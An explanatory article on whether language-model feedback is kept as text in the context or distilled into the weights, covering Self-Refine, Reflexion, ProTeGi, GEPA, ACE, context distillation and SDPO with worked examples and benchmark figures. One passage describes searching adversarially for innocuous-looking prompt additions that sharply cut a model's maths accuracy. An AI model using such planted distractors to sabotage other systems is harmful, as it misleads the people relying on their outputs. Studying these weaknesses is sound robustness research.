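# Keeping Feedback in Context or Distilling It into Weights

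## What does it mean to keep feedback in context or to train it into the weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and its output is often wrong or not what the reader wanted. Feedback is text that describes what was wrong with an output or how to improve it. It can come from a user who asks for a shorter answer, a second model that lists the flaws in an essay, or a faulty program that stops with an error message. Developers can keep the feedback as text and show it to the model whenever it is relevant, or they can train the model on it so that the model behaves better without seeing it again.

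### Weights, context and next-token probabilities

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the same question may get different answers because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways.

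The probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training as guessing, checking and updating. The model guesses the word after "Mary", the training program compares the guess with the actual next word, "had", and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights so that "had" becomes more likely. Repeating this over huge amounts of text leaves facts and habits in the weights. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this built-in knowledge parametric memory, after "parameters", another word for weights.

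The probabilities also depend on the context, which is all the text the model has in front of it: instructions, stored notes, the conversation so far and the part of the answer already written. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a working memory, and it has a maximum size. In symbols, the model computes

P(next token | request, answer so far),

where the bar means "given". Adding a piece of feedback to the context turns this into

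P(next token | request, feedback, answer so far).

The weights are the same in both lines, but the probabilities can differ greatly. When text alone changes a model's behaviour, researchers call it in-context learning.

An ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the file holding the weights stays the same once a server has loaded it, and that every server loads the same file. When the conversation ends, the model no longer has access to what the user explained in it. But Willison cautions that many providers' terms allow them to improve their models based on how customers use them, so a remark typed today may still be used to train a later version.

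### One remark, two routes

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function ended in `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n."

Python's `range` stops just before its second number. With n = 5, `range(1, n + 1)` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while `range(1, n)` stops at 4. The fix is to delete the `+ 1`, but the remark contains no corrected code, so the model has to work that out. The first answer was reasonable, since most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n.

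Suppose that after writing `range(1, n` the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket (the numbers are invented). With the remark in the context, the same model might give 0.2 to the plus sign and 0.8 to the bracket. Keeping feedback as text relies only on this shift. The remark stays in the context and continues to have an effect until the conversation ends. For the remark to affect a later conversation, software outside the model has to save it and insert it again.

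Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps feedback as text in ordinary files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window, into which the software loads instructions written by people and notes the model saved after earlier corrections. Anthropic advises users to write an instruction down when the model makes the same mistake a second time. The remark about n might become the line "When a function returns numbers up to a limit, leave the limit out." Such a line takes up space in every session that loads it, and the model may not follow it, since the files are context and not, in Anthropic's phrase, "enforced configuration". Methods that keep feedback as text differ mainly in how they write, select and edit such notes.

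The other route is to change the weights until the model gives roughly the same probabilities without the remark as it used to give with it. The plus sign should then have a probability near 0.2 even when nobody has mentioned leaving out n. Training a model without a text to behave like a model with it is called context distillation. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call it "baking in" the feedback. Papers on how to do this repeatedly use four terms from language model training.

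**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce given example answers. Here a developer would pair the original request with a function that uses `range(1, n)` and adjust the weights to make each token of that function more probable. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, note that the model continues from someone else's correct tokens during training, but in use it has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes.

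**Reinforcement learning** trains the model using a score instead of an example answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several complete attempts at one problem, called rollouts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If one of four attempts passes a test and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 (common versions also divide by the spread of the scores). Every token in an attempt receives the same number, so the faulty `+ 1` gets the same −0.25 as the function's name, and training doesn't use the words "Don't include n".

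In distillation, a **teacher** supplies target probabilities for each token and a **student** learns to match them. Hübotter and colleagues use one model for both roles and call the teacher a self-teacher. Its context includes the feedback, while the student's contains only the request. The self-teacher recomputes the probability of each token in the student's original answer rather than writing a new one. The tokens that become less likely show where the answer went wrong.

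**KL divergence**, which distillation aims to minimize, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over the possible next tokens, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is zero only when the two are identical. The result depends on which distribution comes first. With the invented probabilities above and natural logarithms, it is about 1.15 with the student as p and 1.36 with the teacher as p. Putting the student first penalizes it most for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution.

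The feedback doesn't have to be intended for training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever the user writes next. In one of its examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model says yes and then adds a sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint goes into the self-teacher's context, and the method compares probabilities as it does for the remark about n.

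*Cortex* (2026) counts a lesson as trained into the weights only if the text improved the model's behaviour in the first place, the change persists after the text is removed, and someone has also checked behaviour unrelated to the lesson. The second condition excludes some systems that look like training. For instance, a system can turn a document into a small set of add-on weights and fetch them only when a request calls for that document. Although these add-ons are weights, the system looks them up much as it would a note. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that use the context for immediate adaptation, keep durable records in outside storage where people can inspect them, and change the weights only for stable skills.

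### How long the lesson has to last

The remark about n may need to last for a few seconds or for years. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that learn from feedback in words, sorts the field by when feedback takes effect, because the same words can do different things at different times. Its example is a programming agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, fixing a reported software bug. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Its developers may later train the model on its successful and failed attempts, and an error message that helped correct one draft then affects all the model's future work. A case between these two extremes is also important for comparing the routes, so it helps to separate three spans of time.

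When feedback is used within one answer, the model drafts the function, receives the remark and corrects the draft before finishing. The remark is already in the context and doesn't need to last beyond it. Keeping the feedback as text is therefore almost the default, and few methods would change the weights for one revision.

When a model retries a task it has failed, we can keep the feedback from earlier attempts in context by adding it to the new prompt, which grows with every failure. Hübotter and colleagues do this but drop the oldest feedback once the prompt reaches 32,000 tokens. Their alternative is to update the weights after each round of attempts and leave the history out of the prompt, so the model slowly specializes in a single question.

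Feedback can also be useful across different tasks. Suppose that next week the user wants a function that lists the pages of a document up to a given page, or the even numbers below a limit. The old request and code are no longer present, and only the general point of the remark is useful. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a test of agent memory, includes this in its definition of memory across episodes, which should keep what is reusable and avoid directly reusing details specific to the old episode. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) similarly distinguishes timescales within a task from those across tasks. It observes that work on memory across tasks has mostly reused stored experience when answering and has paid less attention to consolidating it.

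Success over one span is weak evidence of success over another. A model trained on a single problem until it solves it may have learned something about programming or just the answer to that problem, and we can't tell which from further attempts at the same problem.

### What the remark covers

The feedback "Don't include n" is ambiguous. The user may want only this function to stop before n because of something in the surrounding program, may generally prefer ranges that exclude their upper limit, or may be following a team convention. The ambiguity does no harm while the model is revising the same function, because every reading calls for the same fix, but it matters once the model has to apply the lesson to a different task.

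*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case that is nearly the reverse of the example. A database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly uses `age > 18`, which misses everyone who is exactly 18. The correction is `age >= 18`. Stored as a note, it will help with the next "at least" request, but it would introduce an error into a similar request for people *strictly above* 18. Pu and colleagues therefore store each correction with the conditions under which it applies, and they train a separate component to decide whether a new request should use a stored note or none.

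Training faces the same problem. For a given piece of feedback, Stephan and colleagues distinguish requests that are in scope, out of scope and near scope. Near-scope requests resemble the feedback's subject, but the feedback should not affect them. One of their examples is an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. A request for a basic queue in Python is in scope, and a question about the start of the Haitian revolution is out of scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near scope, because it mentions Python but code would be a useless reply. For the remark about n, a near-scope request might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, where leaving out n gives the wrong total. Stephan and colleagues use GPT-4 to write the in-scope and near-scope requests, and they take the out-of-scope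 ones from an existing dataset. They then train the model to change its answers to the in-scope requests and keep its old answers to the rest.

A single remark may not contain enough information to show how widely it applies. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) train models to suit individual users. They observe that signs of what a user wants are sparse, noisy and dependent on the situation, which makes a lasting preference hard to tell from a requirement of one task. They have the model write down several guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as conversations accumulate. These guesses then guide the training. For example, the guess "This user wants ranges to exclude the upper limit" might start at 2 and rise if the user made the same complaint again.

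Both methods require a decision about which requests the feedback should apply to, but people tend to make it at different times. A stored note enters the context alongside the new request, so the model can still weigh one against the other. People can also limit in advance where the note appears. Claude Code's files, for example, may apply to a whole organization, one user, one project or only certain types of file. With training, developers make much of the decision when they choose the examples, before the next request arrives. The new weights then affect everyone who uses that copy of the model, including people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n and do want n included.

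## How do methods that keep feedback as text work?

The simplest method leaves a critique in the context while the model rewrites its answer. Other methods save short lessons between attempts, edit an instruction that the model reads before every task, or maintain a playbook, which is a stored list of lessons that can run to thousands of words.

### Rewriting one answer

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, have one model write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it. If x is the request, y₀ the first draft and f₀ the critique of that draft, the model M produces each new draft from everything so far:

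yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ).

The old drafts and critiques stay in the context so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop runs for at most four rounds and ends earlier if a critique lists nothing to fix. The last draft is the answer, and none of the other text carries over to the next request.

In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It then critiques the program as slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it uses in the rewrite. The model is instructed to write critiques like this one, which point to a particular part of the answer and propose a change. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with such critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The critiques mattered much less for speeding up programs, where the three scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

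The main experiment compared first drafts with final ones on seven tasks, using the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the preference score for its dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Its maths score barely moved, from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems, so the model had nothing to act on. When the model received outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong, maths scores rose by more than five points.

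### Retrying a failed task

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one attempt to the next as text. The model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a simple rule or another call to a model. If the attempt fails, the model reads the record of it and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software then resets the task and adds the reflection to the context for the next attempt. It keeps only the last one to three reflections and stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

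In one task from ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation, the model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed to use the lamp. In its reflection, the model noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first, and its next attempt succeeded. A note about desk 1 is useful in that room and almost nowhere else, so this kind of memory suits retries better than new tasks.

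The model solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds of attempts when it used reflections, but stopped improving after six or seven rounds without them. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a reflection adds anything to the raw record of the failed attempt. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model scored eight points higher with the last attempt and a reflection in its context than with the last attempt alone.

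Their experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems tested the effects of written reflections and test runs separately. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 60% when it ran tests but wrote no reflections. It solved 52% when it wrote reflections but ran no tests, and 68% when it did both. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense. Without tests, the model could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code.

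GPT-4 wrote those tests itself, which is risky because wrong programs can pass them. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80% to 77%.

### Self-critique without outside evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer without outside feedback. The models they tested struggled to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way and sometimes made them worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that models can correct themselves without outside feedback.

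The results for Self-Refine suggest why the answer depends on the task. If the model has to write a sentence containing 30 given words, it can find a missing word by rereading the sentence. A faulty step in a proof is harder to catch, because the model has to check it with the same judgment that produced it. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current model catches its own mistakes. Researchers have usually addressed the difficulty of self-checking by giving the critic something to check against, such as a test result, a compiler's error message or a known correct answer, and most of the methods below do this.

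### Turning critiques into prompt edits

A reflection on one failed task can also improve a prompt that the model reads before every task of the same kind. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called ProTeGi. It runs the current prompt on 64 examples with known answers and collects the errors. A model reads the errors in groups of four and describes flaws in the prompt that could have caused them. A second model call edits the prompt to fix each flaw, and a third paraphrases the edited prompts. ProTeGi then tests the candidates on samples of the data and carries the best four into the next round. After six rounds, it keeps the best prompt and discards the critiques.

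Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. On average, it improved on the starting prompt by 15.3%. With the same number of candidates, it beat a method that only reworded prompts at random by 3.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many prompts and keeping the best, and the critiques added to it.

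They call the critiques gradients, by analogy with the training of weights. There, a loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∂L/∂θ gives the direction in which changing the weights θ would increase the loss fastest, so training moves them a small step the other way:

θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ,

where α is the step size. In ProTeGi, θ is the prompt, the critique replaces the gradient and an edit replaces the subtraction.

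*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems that make several model calls. Suppose one call writes a search query and another answers a question from the results. If the answer is wrong, a model writes feedback on the answer, uses it to write feedback on the query, and then uses the query feedback to criticize the prompt that produced the query. This imitates the chain rule of calculus, ∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ)(∂L/∂ŷ), which gives the effect of a parameter θ on the loss L through the output ŷ. *TextGrad* gathers feedback on each piece of text from every later step that used it, and the model then edits the prompts.

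A critique works like a gradient in that it turns errors into a proposed direction of change, and passing it backwards helps to find which prompt was responsible. But nothing corresponds to the step size α, because Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large an edit to make. With a true gradient, a small enough step is certain to reduce the loss on the examples used to compute it, but a text edit has no such guarantee. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, call the analogy "functional, not formal", because a critique can be vague, contradictory or wrong.

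Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with made-up operations, and logic puzzles about liars. In some runs, they gave the critic incorrect answers to the training questions. Numerical training on such data would push a model towards wrong answers, but the prompts written with this false feedback did not score significantly worse on any of the three tasks. Asking for a new prompt in a single request also worked about as well as the three-step imitation of the chain rule, except on the logic puzzles in one setting.

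Their explanation is that the edits mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step or not giving up and answering "unknown", and that a model can learn these even from a question with a false answer attached. The feedback still helped on the puzzles and the arithmetic, where prompts based on actual outputs beat prompts that a model had improved without seeing any data. The null results are less certain in the settings that tested each new prompt before adopting it. Melcer and colleagues ran those only five times, compared with 30 for most settings, and five runs are too few to detect a moderate drop.

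### Keeping prompts that are best at something

A method that always edits the prompt with the best average score can get stuck, because fixing that prompt's weaknesses may require an idea found only in a prompt with a lower average. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts, and any prompt that scores best on at least one problem can be used to produce the next one. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, where "Genetic" refers to producing new prompts from old ones and "Pareto" to keeping every prompt that no single other prompt beats on every problem.

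GEPA divides its training problems into a feedback set, used for critiques, and a validation set, used only for scoring. The table below shows an invented pool of four prompts for writing Python functions. The scores are the share of tests passed on four validation problems. Problems 1 to 3 depend on whether a range includes its limit, and problem 4 depends on how the function handles empty input.

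| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Write the function." | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| B: A + "Check whether each limit is included." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| C: A + "Decide what to return for empty input." | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| D: A + "Try the largest value before answering." | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.575 |

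GEPA begins the cycle by choosing a parent prompt. B has the best score on problems 1, 2 and 3, D ties with it on problem 2, and C is best on problem 4. GEPA removes A because it isn't best on any problem, and D because B does at least as well on every problem and better on two. C stays, even though its average is lower than D's, because only C handles empty input. GEPA then picks a parent at random from B and C, weighted by the number of problems on which each leads, so B has a probability of 3/4 and C has 1/4.

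Suppose GEPA draws prompt C. It runs C on a few problems from the feedback set, typically three, and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as error messages. C averages 0.5. A model reads these records and finds that the functions keep including a limit that the request excludes. It then writes prompt E, which keeps C's line about empty input and adds one about limits. E averages 0.7 on the same three problems. GEPA would have discarded E if it had not scored higher than C on them.

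GEPA then runs E on the full validation set, where it scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, an average of 0.8. E joins the pool and replaces C, because it matches or beats C on every problem. B stays because it is still the best on problems 1 and 3. The cycle repeats until the rollout budget runs out, and GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. C already had the line about empty input, which a search that only edited B might have found eventually.

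Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA with Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, varying only the selection rule. The starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always editing the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, keeping the top four as ProTeGi does raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3. In the main comparison, which used GPT-4.1 Mini on six benchmarks including maths, fact checking and following instructions, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 and TextGrad raised it to 59.1. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA beat GRPO on most tasks with far fewer rollouts.

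The weak point of the cycle is the test on a small batch of problems. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that a new prompt can beat its parent on the batch and still do worse on the full validation set, because an edit that fixes three errors may disturb behaviour that was already right. Filling the whole batch with difficult or neglected problems helped early on but did not reliably lead to a better final prompt. Replacing at most one problem in the batch with one aimed at a known weakness of the parent worked better, and raised the mean validation score on six benchmarks for the same number of rollouts.

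### Editing a playbook item by item

GEPA rewrites a prompt in full each time, but a bad rewrite does little damage because the old prompt stays in the pool. A system that keeps one growing memory and rewrites all of it has no such protection. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method of this kind. It was run on AppWorld, where a model writes code to operate simulated email, file and other apps. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no memory at all. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

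Their own method, ACE, keeps the memory as a playbook of separate items and never has a model rewrite the whole playbook. Each item has an identifier, a short lesson and counters for how often it helped or misled. One item might be "If the request says 'below', stop before the limit", marked helpful four times and harmful once. The model attempts a task with the playbook in its context and notes which items it found useful or misleading. A second model call, the Reflector, draws lessons from the attempt. A third, the Curator, turns those lessons into a few new or changed items.

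Ordinary code then merges these changes into the playbook, so unedited items keep their exact wording however long the playbook becomes. To limit its length, the code also removes near-duplicate items, either after each change or only once the playbook no longer fits in the context.

With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. Much of the gain came from the basic design, since ACE still scored 55.1 without a separate Reflector and with only one pass over the training tasks. ACE also needed fewer rollouts than GEPA on this benchmark (357 against 1,434), partly because it does not run a validation test after each edit.

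Zhang and colleagues also tried withholding the correct answers, which shows how much a playbook depends on outside evidence. On AppWorld, the score fell only from 59.4 to 57.2, since running the code already reveals many failures. On FiNER, where the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, a playbook built with the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%, while one built without them reached only 71.1%. When the model updated the playbook during the test without answers, accuracy dropped to 67.3%, below where it started. Yet the same procedure gained 11 points on a set of financial calculations, perhaps because a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a choice among 139 labels.

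Correct answers matter most when the model must learn facts it could not have guessed. This explains why the FiNER result seems to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' finding that false answers did little harm. Their tasks mainly rewarded good working habits, while FiNER rewards knowing how the documents use each label.

### Which steps of the update matter

Zhang and colleagues argue that models work best with long, detailed contexts, while Agrawal and colleagues consider their short prompts an advantage. Vassilyev and colleagues reran both methods on 2026 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the critiques and edits. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 Nano got right. In BrowseComp+, the model answers research questions by searching documents, and in RewardBench2, it ranks answers by quality.

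| Test | Starting context | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| RewardBench2 | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 |

With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ACE led on the first three tests and tied on the last. The comparison wasn't perfectly even because GEPA ran on its lightest setting and ACE in a slightly simplified form. Still, the playbook did better on tasks with many steps, where there are procedures to learn. On RewardBench2, Nano did worse with the playbook than with no learning, and Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step rules interfered with a judgement the model could make naturally. Newer models also leave less room for improvement. On normal AppWorld tasks, ACE had lifted DeepSeek-V3.1 from 63.7% to 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started at 78.0% and rose to 83.3%.

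*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes software that revises both a context and the instructions for building it. The length is also learned, and the resulting contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

Vassilyev and colleagues then added six changes to ACE, separately and together, to find out which ones help. They describe every method of this type with one formula,

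C′ = f(C, g(τ, r, C)),

where C is the current context, τ the record of an attempt and r its result. The function g is the model's critique and f is the edit that follows from it. Two of the changes improve the critique or the edit without requiring any more attempts. One makes the critic fill in a fixed form: whether the failure came from a gap in the playbook, from chance or from a task that was too hard, what the root cause was, and what the playbook lacks. This beat plain ACE in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The other gives the editor a running record of past edits and the reasons for them, so that it doesn't undo a good change once the evidence for it has left the context. It won in five of the eight.

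Comparing several attempts at the same task helped in seven of eight cases. If one attempt succeeds and another fails with the same playbook, the critic can look for the point where they diverge. On RewardBench2, these comparisons raised Nano's score from 62.7% with ACE to 77.8%. When Vassilyev and colleagues combined all six changes and removed them one at a time, removing the comparisons never improved a score. Bringing back tasks that the model had failed earlier was also important in the full combination, where leaving it out lowered Nano's score on BrowseComp+ by 18 points.

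Combining more changes did not always raise the score, however. On the same test, the running record alone scored 56.4%, while all six changes together scored 51.3%. That difference is only about eight of the 150 test questions, so the exact ranking of the changes is less certain than the largest effects.

The same experiments show that a model can forget when its memory is text. Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 practice tasks from AppWorld through 30 rounds of edits. All the versions of the method they tracked solved each task at least once, but later edits often broke tasks that an earlier playbook had handled. With the running record, 92% of these losses were later reversed. Results fluctuated less with the fixed form, but only 76% of the losses were reversed. The starting point also mattered. From an empty playbook, ACE ended at 44.2% on the harder AppWorld tasks, and the full combination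 ended at 72.4%.

*TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is built around comparing attempts. The model tries each task four times. If the results are mixed, a critic looks for the earliest difference between the successes and the failures. If all four succeed or all four fail, it looks for a shared pattern across tasks. The critic can propose an edit, and it also records observations from attempts that need no edit. A reviewer then checks each proposal against the observations from all the tasks. In one case, a proposed rule required the model to give only the answer. The reviewer narrowed the rule to allow explanations where the task permits them, because an observation from another task described a successful response with an explanation outside the answer field.

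The software applies at most four edits at a time, tests the new context on held-out tasks, and keeps the edits only if the score rises. It keeps the observations for a single step. It keeps a record of rejected edits until the model has gone through the training tasks once, to make the critic less likely to propose them again.

Across six benchmarks, TextualRL raised GPT-5.5's average from 58.8% to 83.2%. Averaging the scores for each benchmark gives 73.4% for GEPA, 64.0% for TextGrad and 73.7% for human-written instructions. SkillOpt, another 2026 method that limits the size of each edit and tests it on held-out tasks, came closest at 82.3%. On a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, TextualRL averaged 71.0%. Using one attempt per task instead of four lowered this to 68.4%, and eight attempts raised it only to 71.1%. Removing the review of proposals lowered the score by 2.7 points, the largest drop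 from removing any of the tested parts.

These results support two of Vassilyev and colleagues' conclusions, that comparing attempts at the same task helps and that a careful diagnosis can help more than extra attempts. They also support checking how far a lesson applies before storing it, a question that the remark "Don't include n" raised.

The test on held-out tasks guards against edits that look harmless but lower the model's score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for such edits, limiting it to additions that didn't contradict the task. A prompt with a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" copied from the instructions instead of a number.

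But repeatedly choosing contexts by their score on the same held-out tasks favours lessons that suit those tasks. Huai and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on OfficeQA, which asks questions about business documents, and it reached 62.5% on the tasks used for selection. On new tasks, it scored 47.1% after the first pass through the training tasks, and three more passes brought no lasting improvement.

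## How is feedback trained into the weights?

A playbook or an edited prompt does not change the model's weights. To change them, developers have to turn a written critique into a form a training program can use, such as an example answer for the model to reproduce or a target probability for each token.

### Training on the revised answer

The simplest method adds a training step to Self-Refine. After the model rewrites its answer with the critique in its context, developers remove the first answer and the critique, then fine-tune the model on the original request paired with the rewritten answer.

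*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used this recipe to improve summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 used this feedback to write five revisions. The researchers then asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Human evaluators ranked this revision above a random one 56% of the time, but they ranked the longest revision above a random one 65% of the time.

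They then trained GPT-3 on up to 5,000 of the chosen revisions. This worked as well as or better than training on summaries the annotators had written themselves, so describing a fault taught the model at least as much as demonstrating a good answer. But the method needs a model that can act on a critique. Asked to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Small models have improved greatly since then, but newer methods still depend on the model's ability to act on a critique.

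*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces the human critic with written principles. In each round, a model that already follows instructions uses a randomly chosen principle to criticize and rewrite its own harmful answer. Developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from every round. A simpler variant skips the critique and has the model rewrite the answer directly.

*Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* (2025) applies the recipe where there is very little data. The model answers with a correction or instruction in its context, and is then trained on that answer with the correction or instruction removed. On factual and stylistic tasks, this could beat both keeping the feedback in context and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In early tests, however, the model struggled to combine several pieces of feedback and to keep following earlier rules.

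Fine-tuning on a revision makes every token in it more likely, including those unrelated to the critique. If the model renamed the function while fixing the range, it learns the new name along with the fix. The revision is also only one of many answers the model could have written after reading the critique.

### Copying the effect of a text

The model's full set of probabilities contains more information than one sampled answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation to copy these probabilities. Their text was a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. If C is the prompt, p₀ the original model and pθ the model in training, they minimize

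L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X)),

where X is text from a large general collection. The original model, as teacher, predicts X with the prompt in its context, and the student learns to make the same predictions without it.

Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not start by predicting 64, although it quickly picks up the pattern if someone begins counting. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "Don't include n" would mainly make the model more likely to write that sentence, whereas distillation trains it to write what it would have written with the sentence in its context.

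Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, developed this into a general method for particular tasks. The teacher and student start as the same model, and only their prompts differ. The teacher sees the request x and a helpful text c, and writes an answer y. Training then maximizes the average of

log P_student(y | x), with y sampled from P_teacher(· | x, c).

This gives the same result as minimizing KL(teacher‖student), which equals Σ P_teacher log P_teacher − Σ P_teacher log P_student, because only the second sum depends on the student. Fine-tuning on revisions is therefore a rough form of context distillation that uses one selected answer in place of the teacher's full distribution over answers. Snell and colleagues considered training on sampled answers alone too noisy, so they trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. To save memory,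 they estimated each distribution from 100 sampled tokens.

On ten language tasks, the student scored 9.0 without instructions before training and 34.7 afterwards, while the teacher scored 43.4 with the instructions in its context. Explanations of why example answers were right or wrong, which are close to feedback, were also distilled into the student. It gained most on tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher (the correlation was 0.75), so distilling a text is of little use if the text doesn't improve the model's behaviour in context.

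### Rescoring the student's own answer

When the teacher writes the answers, the student only practises continuing text that is already good. If the student would have written the loop `while i <= n` but the teacher uses `range`, the faulty `<=` never appears in the training text, so training doesn't address it. Training on answers sampled from the student corrects the mistakes the student makes.

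Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In their programming experiments, the model attempts each problem eight times without feedback, and software tests each attempt. The software then builds a prompt for the self-teacher from the problem and whatever feedback is available, such as an error message or a successful attempt from the same group. With this prompt in context, the self-teacher rescores the student's original answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

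If x is the request, f the feedback, hₜ the part of the answer before token t, and πθ the model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL(πθ(· | x, hₜ) ‖ stopgrad[πθ(· | x, f, hₜ)]).

The "stopgrad" prevents the update from passing through the teacher. The teacher and student are the same model, so without it, training could reduce the difference between them by making the teacher more like the student. If both gave the faulty plus sign a probability of 0.9, the loss at that token would be zero, and the model would have learned to ignore the feedback.

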